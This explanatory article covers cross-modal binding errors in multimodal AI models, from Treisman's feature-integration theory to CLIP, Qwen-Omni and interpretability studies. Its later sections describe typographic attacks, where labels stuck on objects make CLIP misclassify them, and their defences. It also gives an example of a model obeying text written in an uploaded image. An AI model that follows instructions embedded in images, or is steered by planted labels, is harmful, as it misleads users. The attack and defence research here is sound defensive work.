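# Cross-modal binding errors in multimodal AI models

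## What binding means and how a model joins images, sound and text

Binding means determining which features belong to the same object, person, event or source. A picture of a red square and a blue circle has the same list of features as a picture of a blue square and a red circle: red, blue, square and circle. To describe either picture correctly, or to click on the red thing in it, a viewer also needs to know which colour goes with which shape. A binding error occurs when the viewer perceives every feature correctly but joins one of them to the wrong thing.

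Multimodal AI models take in several kinds of input, called modalities, such as text, images, video and sound. They have to match a voice to a face, a question to a region of a photograph, or a written command to whoever issued it. A mistake in that matching is a cross-modal binding error. These errors can be hard to spot because the answer may be fluent and mostly accurate, with one fact attached to the wrong person.

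*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a scene with two codes. The feature code *F* has one entry per possible feature, set to 1 if the feature is present, and the object code *O* has one entry per possible object. *O* determines *F*, but different scenes can share the same *F*. With two colours and two shapes, there are four possible objects, and seven different scenes contain both colours and both shapes (two scenes with two objects, four with three, and one with all four). If the seven are equally likely, knowing only *F* leaves log₂ 7, or about 2.8 bits, of uncertainty about which objects are present. With seven colours and seven shapes, all present, Huang and colleagues put this uncertainty at 47.7 bits. For any internal state *Z* of a model, they define binding information as *I(O;Z) = H(O) − H(O|Z)*, which measures how much knowing *Z* reduces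 uncertainty about the objects. A stricter version, *I(O;Z|F)*, counts only the information about the objects that *F* does not already provide.

### Where the idea comes from

The psychologists Treisman and Gelade (1980) proposed in *A Feature-Integration Theory of Attention* that human vision registers colour, orientation and other simple features early, automatically and across the whole visual field at once. Attention then moves from one location to the next and acts as the "glue" that joins the features at each. They tested this with cards of up to 30 coloured letters. When six people looked for a green T among brown Ts and green Xs, a target distinguished only by its combination of colour and shape, search time rose linearly, by about 60 milliseconds per letter. When the target was blue or an S, and so had a feature no other letter shared, each extra letter added about 3 milliseconds.

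The theory also predicts that people without time to attend to each item may combine features wrongly, seeing a red rose in a green vase as a green rose in a red vase. Treisman and Hilary Schmidt tested for these "illusory conjunctions" in 1982, in experiments reprinted as *Illusory Conjunctions in the Perception of Objects* (2012). Its opening lists the allocation of "voices to speakers" among the bindings that feel automatic, so this early work already recognised cross-modal binding. *Intrusions into the shadow of attention* (Henderson and McClelland, 2020) describes one of the experiments. Participants briefly saw four coloured shapes between two black digits, and had to report the digits first and then the one shape that a cue indicated. They made more conjunction errors, in which they reported a feature of another shape, than feature errors, in which they reported a feature that appeared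 nowhere on that trial.

Psychologists still disagree about what causes illusory conjunctions. Henderson and McClelland attribute most of those between close neighbours to crowding, a limit on how well people see items packed together, and note that the errors persist even when the display stays up for 15 seconds. Their own experiments with widely spaced letters also fit the original theory badly, because errors depended on where the target stood relative to a nearby digit and hardly at all on whether the other letter lay inside the attended region. *Demystifying visual awareness* adds that the 1982 experimenters adjusted display times until the task was hard enough to produce errors. Comparing conjunction errors with absent-colour errors is still valid despite these objections, and it is the part of this research most useful for studying AI. Someone who guesses among four colours will name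 the other letter's colour a quarter of the time and an absent colour half the time. Conjunction errors are therefore evidence of misbinding, in a person or a model, only when they exceed half the number of absent-colour errors.

Campbell, Rane and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to vision-language models (VLMs), which take images and text and answer in text, in *Understanding the Limits of Vision Language Models*. They argue that interference is a risk for any system, brain or network, that uses one shared set of resources to represent several objects at once. How much information the model keeps about which features belong to which object then depends a good deal on how it is built.

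### One vector for the picture, one for the caption

OpenAI's CLIP, released in 2021, is the standard example of a model that matches pictures to captions. An image encoder cuts the picture into patches and processes them together to produce a single vector, a long list of numbers. A text encoder produces a vector for the caption. The model scales both vectors to the same length and takes their dot product, which is high when they point in similar directions. During training, it scores every possible pairing in a batch of pictures and their captions, then adjusts its weights to raise the scores of the true pairs and lower the rest. To label a new picture, it scores several candidate captions and picks the one with the highest score.

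This procedure does very little to reward binding. A random batch seldom contains both "a red square and a blue circle" and "a blue square and a red circle", so a list of features is usually enough to find the right caption. *Is CLIP ideal?* (2025) proves that, under stated conditions, the image vector is identical when two objects exchange attributes. One condition is that pictures of the same object in different colours lie closer together than pictures of different objects. Another is that each colour word lies equally close to both objects. Roughly, the vector for a red car is then the car's vector plus a little "red", and the vector for a black ball is the ball's vector plus a little "black". A picture of both objects gives a vector that combines car, ball, red and black, and so does a picture of a black car and a red ball.

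Real encoders meet such conditions only roughly, and experiments show that their vectors keep some information about which attributes belong to which object. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) trained simple linear classifiers to read an object's attributes off CLIP's vectors. Accuracy on image vectors was about 0.9 with two objects in the scene and fell to around 0.6 with many, while accuracy on text vectors stayed above 0.8. Much of CLIP's binding error therefore arises when it compares image vectors with text vectors.

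Measurements by Huang and colleagues suggest why. They used crowded pictures of 18 coloured shapes and a different image encoder, DINOv2-Large, which also produces one summary vector per picture. Their best decoder recovered 48.5% of the binding information from that vector. A linear decoder recovered 14.3%, and less than 1% once they subtracted what the feature list already supplied. A dot product with a caption's vector is also a linear readout, so a model that can only compare vectors could make little use of binding information stored this way. This inference applies results from one encoder to another, and the scenes tested were very crowded. But the team recovered 92.2% when they decoded from the full set of patch vectors, before these were condensed.

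### One sequence of tokens

Models that hold conversations about pictures and video keep those patches. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) describes a recent model from the Chinese company Alibaba that also processes sound. The model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A vision encoder turns each picture or video frame into patch tokens. For sound, the model first computes a spectrogram, a record of the energy in each of 128 frequency bands over time, and an audio encoder turns that into one token for every 160 milliseconds. All the tokens are now vectors that the language model can process, and the model puts them in one sequence.

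A model that processes video with a soundtrack must put the visual and audio tokens in some order. *Out of Sight, Still in Mind* (2026) describes how the earlier Qwen2.5-Omni cuts the timeline into short chunks and places each chunk's visual tokens first, followed immediately by its audio tokens. The attention layers then join the two streams. They compare each token with the tokens before it, weight those earlier tokens by how well they match, and add a weighted mixture of their contents to the token's own. Information about a face can reach the token for a voice only through these layers.

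Attention alone ignores order, so the model needs information about each token's position and time. The common method is rotary position embedding, which rotates pairs of numbers inside each token's vector by an angle proportional to its position. The match between two tokens then depends on how far apart they are. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3-Omni Technical Report* (2025) describes a version with three coordinates: time, row and column. A text token has the same number for all three. The patches of a still image share one time value and differ in row and column. In video, the time value also increases from frame to frame in step with real time. For audio tokens, only the time value changes. *When Does Sharing Work?* (2026) notes of a similar scheme that a sound "has no meaningful place in a spatial grid". The Qwen Team found that the time coordinates became too sparse to work well for long videos,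 so Qwen3.5-Omni also receives timestamps in seconds, written as text.

Suppose a clip shows a woman on the left and a man on the right, and someone says "no" at 3.2 seconds. At 160 milliseconds per step, that is time step 20. The patch with the woman's mouth might have the coordinates time 20, row 4, column 3, and the patch with the man's mouth time 20, row 4, column 12. The audio token for "no" also has time 20, but nothing in its coordinates favours column 3 over column 12. The coordinates therefore match the word to both mouths in time without identifying the speaker.

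The model has to infer who is speaking from evidence such as lips that move in step with the sound, a voice that suits one speaker better, or a name somebody used earlier. Some of this evidence is lost before it reaches the model. Gemini models keep one frame per second and a single audio channel from an uploaded video, according to documentation that Flipp_Fuzz quotes in *Is audio in videos really processed at 1Kbps and not 16Kbps?*, a thread on Google's developer forum. A single channel removes the difference between left and right that helps a listener locate a voice. At one frame per second, the model gets only one still picture for every few syllables. An older version of Google's *Explore audio capabilities with the Gemini API* gave the rate for sound as 32 tokens per second, so the model would have had 32 audio tokens for each frame.

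Chodavarapu (2026) writes in *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* that image models have no component dedicated to attaching features to objects, so general-purpose attention layers must do it. Researchers have found that some models learn to use internal signals, called position IDs, to look up an object's features. But any such mechanism is learned in training and may not work for crowded scenes or inputs designed to mislead the model.

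### Telling the failures apart

A binding error is one of several mistakes that can lead to the same wrong answer. The features are all present in the input, but the model joins one to the wrong thing. For example, it correctly recognizes the word "no" but attributes it to the man when the woman said it. *Who Says What* (2026) treats assigning an utterance to the wrong visible person as a failure of binding.

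Modality dominance occurs only when inputs conflict. Suppose a clip shows a drummer while the soundtrack plays a flute. If a model is asked what it can hear and answers "drums", it has relied on the picture and neglected the sound, which is a fault because the question was about the sound. Favouring one input is not in itself a fault when the inputs concern the same thing. In the McGurk effect, for example, seeing a speaker's lip movements changes the syllable a listener reports hearing.

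In source confusion, the model reads or hears content correctly but attributes it to the wrong source. For example, a user uploads a photograph of a whiteboard with "answer in French" written on it and asks for a summary. The model writes the summary in French because it has treated the words in the picture as the user's request.

All of these differ from inventing an object outright, as when a model reports a dog in a photograph of an empty room. That is closer to what psychologists call a feature error, because nothing in the input supplied the dog. Chodavarapu looked for a link between the two kinds of error on 200 images, comparing one model's accuracy on questions about position, colour, number and parts with how often it wrongly answered whether an object was present. The correlation was about −0.05, with a 95% interval from −0.19 to 0.09. The measurement is noisy because there were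 few questions per image, but it makes a moderate link unlikely. A model that seldom invents objects may therefore still make many binding errors.

Sorting an answer into one of these groups requires control tests. If the model names the flute when given only the soundtrack but not when the picture is added, dominance is a fair diagnosis. If it cannot name the flute in either case, the problem is poor audio recognition. Correct answers need checking too. On one set of 500 questions about parts and wholes (which of two things wears the other, for instance), Chodavarapu found that six models scored between 66% and 95% with a plain gray image in place of the photograph, even though that image gave them nothing to bind.

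### Attack success rate and activation patching

Researchers who study deliberate attacks usually report an attack success rate, the share of trials in which the model gives the answer or takes the action that the attacker chose. If an attacker sticks "salt" labels on 100 jars of sugar and the model calls 60 of them salt, the rate is 60%. This rate needs to be compared with a baseline, because if the model called 15 of the jars salt when they had no labels, the labels added only 45 percentage points. Some researchers also change the denominator by excluding items that the model got wrong before the attack, so rates from different papers are seldom directly comparable. A high rate shows that an attack works, but not which of the failures above made it work.

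Activation patching is a way to look for the cause. A researcher runs the model on a picture of a red square and a blue circle, asks for the colour of the square, and saves the internal states. They run it again with the colours swapped, so that the right answer is "blue". Then they repeat the second run, but overwrite the state at a chosen layer and token with the one saved from the first run. If the answer changes from "blue" to "red", that state carried information the model was using to answer. A common score is (patched − second) / (first − second), where each term is the model's preference for "red" over "blue" in that run. The score is 0 if the patch had no effect and 1 if it fully restored the first run's preference.

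Decoding experiments like those of Huang and colleagues cannot settle this, as they acknowledge, because a decoder may find information that the model never uses. Patching can also mislead. It may have no effect only because the model keeps a second copy of the information elsewhere, and it can create a combination that no real input would produce. It also requires access to a model's internals, so outside researchers can mostly use it only on models with downloadable weights.

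In such failures, "deception" can refer to two events, neither of which requires the model to intend anything. An outsider may deceive the model by labelling the jar or writing on the whiteboard, or the model's wrong report may deceive its user, who reads in the minutes of a meeting that the man refused and has no reason to doubt it. The first can cause the second, but an ordinary binding error can mislead a user just as badly without an attacker.

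## Matching colours to shapes in a crowded picture

Binding errors are easiest to study in pictures of plain coloured shapes, because the experimenter knows every correct pairing and can add objects or shared features at will. Campbell and colleagues gave such pictures to four leading models of 2024: GPT-4v, GPT-4o, Gemini Ultra 1.5 and Claude Sonnet 3.5. One task was a version of Treisman and Gelade's visual search. When the models had to say whether a field of red circles contained a green circle, all four were right every time, with 4 to 50 distractors. In another version, the target was a green L among red Ls and green Ts, so the models could not identify it by colour or shape alone. Accuracy was about 90% with five objects and fell substantially as the number of objects increased. Both versions used the same range of object numbers, so the number of objects alone cannot explain the drop.

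The models had a similar limit when counting. They were accurate up to about five objects and much worse from six onwards. They did best when every object had its own colour and shape, and worst when all the objects were identical. Campbell and colleagues attribute this to interference as well, but the counting results are weaker evidence of binding errors in the narrow sense. A picture of identical red circles has no second colour for a model to attach to the wrong circle, and the model may instead be counting some circles twice.

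In the most direct test, the models had to list every object in scenes of 10 to 15 flat shapes or 8 to 12 three-dimensional ones. The team measured each scene's potential for confusion by counting "feature triplets", sets of three objects where one pair shares a feature and another pair shares a different feature. A green X, a green triangle and a yellow triangle form a triplet, and a model that mixes them up may report a yellow X. Four objects that all differ in colour and shape contain no triplets, while a red square, a red circle, a blue square and a blue circle contain four, because any three of them qualify.

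The models made the most errors in scenes with the most triplets. The team scored errors by edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn the model's list into the correct one. The score therefore also includes objects the model left out or invented. It shows that shared features make descriptions worse, but not how many errors were swapped features.

### Are the pairings lost in the image encoder?

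A model could make these errors because its image encoder loses the pairings, or because the language model fails to use them. Huang and colleagues' measurements of the encoder DINOv2-Large suggest that the problem is mostly in the language model. Their crowded test pictures had 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which objects were present. The researchers trained decoders to predict whether each possible object was there, then added up the decoders' average prediction losses. This sum estimates the uncertainty that remains once the encoder's output is known, and on average it is at least as large as the true value.

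With the full set of patch vectors, only 3.1 bits of uncertainty remained. To isolate the information about how features are paired, we subtract the information the patches carry about the feature list alone, using the identity *I(O;Z|F) = I(O;Z) − I(F;Z)*. This leaves 31.0 bits out of a possible 32.9, or 94%. The same calculation for the encoder's single summary vector gives 42%.

The decoder that did well on the patches was a simple form of attention. For each possible object, such as a red square, it learned a query, weighted the patches by how well they matched the query, and read the answer from the weighted average. When the object was in the picture, the highest weight almost always fell on the right patch. A language model's attention layers could in principle do the same. However, nobody has shown this for every encoder, and the models that Campbell and colleagues tested do not use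 DINOv2.

The encoder still affects how much pairing information can be recovered. Huang and colleagues also tested condensed vectors, which combined the summary vector with an average of the patches. When they lowered the camera in rendered scenes so that objects hid more of one another, the share of pairing information they could recover fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Raising CLIP's input resolution from 224 to 336 pixels increased the share from 47.7% to 56.4% on pictures of coloured shapes.

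### How one model looks up an object

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced the lookup inside Qwen2-VL-7B, a small model with downloadable weights. They showed it a grid of objects with a caption that described all but one, and had it describe the remaining object. They found that the model does this with position IDs, which are signals for an object's location that it learns to compute. These are distinct from the row and column coordinates that its designers build into every patch.

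Jiahai Feng and Jacob Steinhardt found in 2023 that language models use "binding IDs", vectors that mark which items go together without describing either item. Given "Ann lives in Rome and Bob lives in Oslo", a model adds one vector to its states for Ann and Rome and another to its states for Bob and Oslo. To answer where Ann lives, it finds the city with the same vector as Ann. Altering these vectors makes the model pair the wrong items in predictable ways. Feng and Steinhardt later worked with Stuart Russell on probes that extract such pairings from a model. In pictures, an object's location can serve as the shared marker.

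Suppose a picture has a red square at top left, a blue circle at top right, a red circle at bottom left and a green triangle at bottom right. The caption reads "a red square, a blue circle, a green triangle and a", so the model should continue with "red circle".

Each layer of the model contains many attention heads, which are units that each do their own matching. Heads mainly in layers 15 to 17 first match the caption to the picture. They compare the words "blue circle" with the patches and add the position of the matching patches to the caption's tokens, which then carry "top right" as well as "blue" and "circle". At the last word of the caption, heads in layers 18 to 21 use these stored positions to compute the one the caption has not yet covered, which is bottom left. Heads in layers 21 to 27 then attend to the patches there and copy out "red" and "circle".

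An error can enter at the matching stage. The words "red square" match the top-left patches best, but they also partly match the red circle, as do the words "blue circle". The caption's tokens may then carry a weak signal for "bottom left", as if the caption had already described that object. This blurs the position that the model computes for the missing object, and the last set of heads may collect features from two places. The model might repeat "blue circle", or produce "green circle" by taking the colour from the neighbouring triangle. This example is hypothetical, but Assouel and colleagues found that, on average, position signals are weaker when objects share features, both in the caption's tokens and at the last word.

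### Swapping two addresses

To identify these heads, the team used activation patching on pictures of two objects. They ran the model on a copy of the picture with the objects swapped and saved the heads' outputs at the last word. When they put the position heads' outputs into the original run, the model shifted towards the colour of the object that the caption had already named, because the position taken from the swapped picture was that object's position in the original.

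A further experiment tested the position IDs themselves. In an attention layer, each patch has a key, a vector that the layer compares with the current query to decide how much attention the patch gets. The team showed the model four objects, all different in colour and shape, and had it complete sentences such as "In this image, the color of the square is". For two positions A and B, they took the average difference between the keys over many pictures:

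*D(A→B) = average of (key at B − key at A)*

They then changed the keys of the two objects:

*new key of A = key of A + D(A→B)*

*new key of B = key of B − D(A→B)*

The method assumes that a key is roughly the sum of two parts, one for what the object looks like and one for where it is. The appearance parts average out over many pictures, so D is just the position part of B minus the position part of A. Adding D to A's key keeps A's appearance but gives it B's position, and subtracting D from B's key gives B the position of A. If the model finds the square's colour by looking up A's original position, it will now find the other object there.

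When the team changed the keys in layers 21 to 28, the model gave the other object's colour 93% to 99% of the time, depending on the pair of positions. The swap had far less effect when they applied it only to earlier layers or to all layers. This is strong evidence that the model uses addresses to retrieve colours, because the edit used no information about the colours in that picture.

There is only partial evidence that weak addresses cause natural errors. With nine objects, the model described the missing one correctly 99% of the time when all the colours and shapes were different, and 89% of the time when the objects shared three colours and three shapes. With sixteen objects, accuracy was 79% when the features were more varied and 59% when they were less varied. Assouel and colleagues then took the less varied pictures and replaced the model's layer-18 state at the last word with an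 average state from more varied pictures in which the missing object was in the same place. Accuracy rose to 94% with nine objects and 70% with sixteen, closing about half of each gap.

This patch in effect gives the model the location, so it tests a cause and could not serve as a repair. Even then, the model made more errors than it did on varied pictures. The remaining errors must have another cause, perhaps the retrieval step or the average state being a poor substitute for the real one. Assouel and colleagues studied only one model, and they do not know why shared features weaken the position signals.

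### Why shared features interfere

Haputhanthri, Campbell and colleagues (2026), in *Binding Visual Features Point by Point*, trace the interference to how models represent objects. A model could represent a green T by combining a code for green with a code for T, in which case its codes for a green T and a green L would overlap. Or it could have a separate code for every combination, with no overlap. To find out which kind Qwen2.5-VL-7B uses, the researchers showed it single objects in four colours and four shapes and compared the resulting vectors. The vectors for two objects that shared one feature were moderately similar. The overall pattern of similarities correlated at 0.93 with the pattern expected from overlapping codes and at 0.63 with the pattern expected from separate codes. Overlapping codes also fitted the results for Gemma-3-12B and LLaVA-1.5-7B better.

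A rough calculation shows why overlap is a problem for attention. A model looking for a green T might give each object one point per matching feature and weight it by *e* raised to the power of its score. One of the team's picture sets had 50 objects: one target, about 33 objects that shared either its colour or its shape, and about 16 that shared neither. The target would get about 7% of the attention, and the half-matching objects together would get 79%. The model would then be processing a blend of green Ls and red Ts, which contains both "green" and "T" whether or not the picture has a green T. But in a field of red circles, any trace of green shows that the target is there, which would explain why the 2024 models never failed the easy search.

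When Haputhanthri and colleagues measured attention in these pictures, most of the attention given to distractors did go to those that shared a feature with the target. But overlapping codes do not make errors inevitable. If each matching feature in the example above were worth five points, the target would get 82% of the attention. How prone a model is to these errors depends on how strongly it has learned to favour a full match over a partial one.

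A model could avoid binding errors by using a separate code for each combination of colour and shape, but it would need many more codes. Fifteen colours and fifteen shapes would take 225 codes instead of 30, and the model would have no code ready for a combination it had never seen. Campbell and colleagues therefore argue that binding errors are a side effect of something useful, since only a model that builds objects out of reusable features can mix those features up.

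### Pointing at one object at a time

People avoid interference by attending to objects in turn. Molmo, a family of open models, does something similar in writing. When a user asks how many people are in a photograph, Molmo writes the coordinates of each person and then the total. Its training rewarded only the text, so Haputhanthri and colleagues wanted to know whether the model's attention also moves from person to person as it writes.

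In Molmo-7B, the centre of attention moved from object to object and matched the written coordinates most closely in layer 19. When the team replaced the attention pattern for one object with the pattern for an object later in the list, the model wrote the later object's coordinates and continued from there, skipping the objects in between. When they substituted the pattern for an earlier object, the model resumed where it had left off instead of starting again from that point. So the attention pattern controls where the model points, but the model also keeps some record of what it has already covered.

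They then trained one version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B to answer immediately and another to give each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. For the search task, both versions trained on 2,000 pictures, each with 50 objects and at most one target, and were tested on colour and shape combinations that had never been targets in training. Both were almost perfect when the new pictures had one target. When there were more targets, which should make the task easier, only the version that gave coordinates stayed accurate. The other had apparently learned some statistical regularity of pictures with a single target instead of learning to search.

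In the counting task, both versions were trained on pictures with up to ten objects and then tested on pictures with 11 to 15. The version that pointed did well. The other fell to 0% at the larger counts, but this probably overstates the difference in how well the two perceived the pictures. A model trained only on answers up to "ten" may not output "thirteen", however well it perceives the picture. With photographs of real scenes, the version that pointed again did better on larger numbers, though both did poorly even on numbers they had been trained on.

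Compared with other variants, the model did best when it wrote each object's coordinates immediately before describing it. This fits the account by Assouel and colleagues, because a written location gives the model a clean address from which to retrieve the object's features. Results were worse when the model described each object before locating it. They were also worse when it wrote dots in place of coordinates, so writing more text is not enough. Instructions alone are not enough either, since the same model counted very badly before training when it was given the same instructions to point.

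Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that learning to point eliminates binding errors. Their evidence supports this claim for simple shapes and for tasks the model was specifically trained on. They scored whether the final answer was right and did not compare swapped features with invented ones, so they did not measure binding errors directly. They also say that their training method, which needs worked examples of pointing for each task, is unlikely to be practical for a broad range of tasks.

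### Training on near misses

A more common approach is to train a model on "hard negatives", wrong answers that differ from the right one in a single detail. For a question about the colour of a handle, a wrong answer might be the colour of something else in the photograph. Chodavarapu tested this on three small models with 2,860 questions about colour, position, number and parts. The first version of the training was seriously flawed because about 97% of the positions it scored were image placeholders and only a few were words of the answer. Chodavarapu corrected this and compared the results with and without the photographs.

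On new questions of the same kind, LLaVA-1.5-7B's score rose from 48.5% to 51.1%, which was not statistically significant. When a plain grey image replaced each photograph, its score rose from 39.2% to 44.6%. It had therefore learned more about how the questions were worded than about what the pictures showed. On colour questions, the ones closest to matching colours with shapes, its score fell from 73.3% to 72.4%. Idefics2-8B hardly changed overall. Only LLaVA-NeXT-7B clearly improved, from 53.0% to 59.8%, mainly on position and counting.

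The training did more for questions about position in an independent test called CV-Bench, where each question has two options and chance is 50%. Chodavarapu asked every question with the options in both orders and averaged the results:

| Model | Before training | Trained on all question types | Trained on position only | Trained on the other types only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 57.6% | 60.8% | 64.5% | 57.6% |
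| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 62.8% | 85.9% | 87.1% | 66.1% |
| Idefics2-8B | 63.8% | 69.8% | 68.7% | 66.1% |

Most of the gain depended on training with questions about position, so practice with colours, numbers and parts did not produce a general skill of relating features to objects. Training LLaVA-NeXT-7B only on questions whose answer was "left" or "right" did improve its score on questions about "above" and "below" by 13.4 points, about two-thirds of the gain from training on all the position questions. But no model gained more than about 3 points when tested on true or false statements about position.

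Training with hard negatives steers a model towards the right answer without specifying how to reach it. Training a model to point changes the steps it takes, which may be why this method carried over better to new pictures. However, the two studies used different models and tasks, so their results are not directly comparable.

### The strongest models

Most of these experiments used small models, and the large ones that Campbell and colleagues tested are two years old. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) reports more recent results from 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated attempts and close variants of the same question. The highest score on this stricter measure was 92.4%, which Faisal (2026) attributes to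 OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. Each group of questions was based on one that at least one of five models from earlier in 2026 had answered incorrectly, so these failure rates are probably higher than the rates for easy questions in general.

Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than it did with text. That category is far wider than binding. One question is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. A model could detect all the steam but assign it to the wrong mug, which would be a binding error, or it could miss a faint wisp. *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026) also groups binding errors with other mistakes. It attributes 20% of 8,573 failures by 24 models on visual reasoning tasks to a misidentified object, person or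 role. That group includes binding errors, such as giving the right person the wrong role, as well as errors such as taking a dog for a wolf.

Results on spatial questions suggest that the strongest models now handle many bindings at least as well as people. In *FlowBench* (2026), GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relations such as left and right or nearer and farther, compared with 87.2% for people. The comparison is rough because the people and the models answered different subsets of the questions. It is also weak evidence about scenes with dozens of similar objects, where the older models did worst.

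The wrong answers could show how much of the remaining failure is due to binding. Another question in *Humanity's First Exam* asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. A model that gives the colour of a neighbouring letter may have bound the colour wrongly or picked out the wrong letter. If it names a colour that appears nowhere on the sign, it has misperceived or invented the colour. As with Treisman's experiments on people, the useful figure is how much more often the model gives a neighbouring letter's colour than it would by guessing.

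## Labels that override the object they are stuck on

In March 2021, a team at OpenAI stuck a paper label with the word "iPod" on a Granny Smith apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the written word "pizza" also made CLIP classify a dog as a pizza. The team called this a typographic attack, in which someone places misleading text in a scene or image to change a model's output.

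The attack came out of research on CLIP's individual neurons by Goh, Olah and colleagues, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021). They found neurons that respond to one subject in several forms. One responds to photographs of spiders, drawings of Spider-Man and the written word "spider". Another responds to both piggy banks and "$$$", and OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons* describes how the team exploited this neuron to make CLIP classify a dog as a piggy bank. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, had noticed that the model was learning to read and suggested attacking it with text. Nobody had set out to teach CLIP to read, but captions on the internet often repeat words visible in the picture, so recognizing those words helps a model match captions correctly.

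*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* shows a picture of a meerkat with the word "iPod" repeated eight times across it. CLIP gave "iPod" a probability of 95.5% and "meerkat" 0.2%. Four of the five runners-up were small furry animals, though, so the meerkat still had some influence on the scores.

### How a few letters outweigh a fruit

CLIP picks the candidate caption with the highest score. Suppose that the picture's vector is roughly a sum of one part for the fruit and one part for the written word, and ignore the rescaling of vectors to the same length. The scores might then add up as follows (these numbers are invented):

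| Contribution | "a photo of an apple" | "a photo of an iPod" |
|---|---|---|
| From the fruit | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| From the written word | 0.01 | 0.12 |
| Total | 0.26 | 0.29 |

Without the label, "apple" would win by 0.08. The word on the label favours "iPod" by 0.11 and the fruit's contribution does not change, so "iPod" wins by 0.03. CLIP multiplies its scores by about 100 before converting them to probabilities, so a lead of 0.03 becomes odds of *e*³ to 1, or about 20 to 1, and the model gives "iPod" a probability of about 95%. If a smaller label contributed half as much, "apple" would win by 0.025.

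The error also depends on which captions the model can choose from. If "iPod" were not among them, the label could cause an error only by raising the score of another wrong caption.

### The heads that carry the word

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) traced how the word gets into the picture's vector. They studied five versions of CLIP from OpenCLIP, an open-source project. These versions add a summary token to the patches. Attention heads copy information from the patches into this token, and its final state becomes the picture's vector.

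The team printed a wrong class name at a random place on each picture in a set with 100 classes. At every layer, they trained two linear classifiers, called probes, on the summary token, one to identify the object and the other to identify the printed word. The object probe's accuracy rose gradually through the layers. The word probe's accuracy was low in the early layers, then rose sharply in the second half of the network and ended above 99% in every model.

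To find the heads responsible, the team used 10,000 photographs with words printed along the bottom edge. For each photograph, they measured how much of a head's attention to the patches fell on the writing:

*text share = attention on patches with text / attention on all patches*

Each head's score is the sum of these shares. In the smallest model, a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. The word probe's accuracy began to climb quickly only after these heads.

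A head can attend to text without affecting the answer, so Hufe and colleagues also changed where the suspect heads attended. When they forced these heads to attend more to the summary token itself, which leaves a head copying little from the patches, CLIP chose the printed word less often. Forcing the heads to attend more to the patches had the opposite effect. This is good evidence that the heads carry the word into the picture's vector.

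Dyslexify, the team's defence, goes through the heads from the highest score down, setting each one's contribution to the summary token to zero. It leaves a head switched off only if this improves accuracy on pictures with misleading words. It stops when accuracy on ordinary pictures would fall by one percentage point, or when ten heads in a row bring no improvement. It switched off 8 to 29 heads per model, at most about a tenth of the total.

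Joanna Materzyńska, Antonio Torralba and David Bau had already shown in 2022 that a learned projection can separate visual and written concepts in CLIP's vectors. Dyslexify needs no such training, and it identifies the parts of the network that cause labels to override objects.

### What switching them off gains and costs

On test pictures with a printed word, accuracy rose by 17 to 22 points, for example from 51.9% to 72.2% in the second-smallest model. On three other collections, which include photographs of objects with real sticky notes, it rose by 9 to 31 points. Accuracy on the ordinary versions of the test pictures changed by less than one point.

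The method also helped a CLIP model that classifies skin lesions. On one set of melanoma images, misleading words cut its accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%, and switching off the heads raised it to 81.4%. Naming a false diagnosis is a simpler attack than writing an order for the model to follow.

However, the method makes the models much worse at reading. Hufe and colleagues showed them pictures of single words and had them choose the right word from a list. The smallest model's accuracy with short lists fell from 55.5% to 25.0%, and the losses across all models and both list lengths ranged from about 8 to 30 percentage points. That would rule out the method for a model that has to tell two medicine bottles apart by their labels.

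A cruder defence, blurring any text that a detector found in the picture, worked better than switching off heads. In the model that gained most from Dyslexify, accuracy under attack was 46.7% with no defence, 68.8% with the heads switched off and 79.6% with blurring. Blurring did better at all five model sizes and hardly affected ordinary pictures. However, it requires running an extra program on every picture, while switching off heads adds no work once it is done. Blurring also removes useful text along with misleading text.

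Neither result necessarily applies to conversational models. Dyslexify protects only the summary token, while models such as LLaVA use the image patches, so the word on the label can still reach the language model.

### Finding the heads without labelled pictures

Dyslexify needs pictures whose correct classes are known, because it checks accuracy after every step. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) removed this requirement in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. For each head in the last fifth of the network, they trained a sparse dictionary, which breaks the head's output into many features, only a few of which are active for any one picture.

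They then collected the pictures that activated each feature most and calculated how similar those pictures were to one another. The pictures that activate a feature for Siamese cats look alike, while those that activate a feature for writing may include book covers, watermarks and engraved plaques, which have little in common apart from the text. Heads whose features have unusually low similarity scores are therefore likely to be the ones that carry information about written words, and they can be found without anyone describing what the pictures show.

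Liu and colleagues forced these heads to attend only to the summary token. They also tried an on-demand version, which intervenes only when a head's output is unusually strong compared with its output on pictures without text. The table gives average accuracy over five CLIP models. Defense-Prefix, from Hiroki Azuma and Yusuke Matsui (2023), adds a learned token to the class names that CLIP compares with the picture.

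| Defence | Ordinary pictures | RTA-100 (1,000 attacked pictures) | Disentangling (under 200 photos with sticky notes) | Pictures with AI-generated signs and other text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.5% | 55.1% | 45.6% | 57.7% |
| Defense-Prefix | 81.4% | 63.6% | 67.8% | 70.1% |
| Dyslexify | 81.3% | 66.1% | 63.7% | 71.4% |
| Liu and colleagues, always on | 80.5% | 69.9% | 82.4% | 75.3% |
| Liu and colleagues, on demand | 81.4% | 67.7% | 76.8% | 74.8% |

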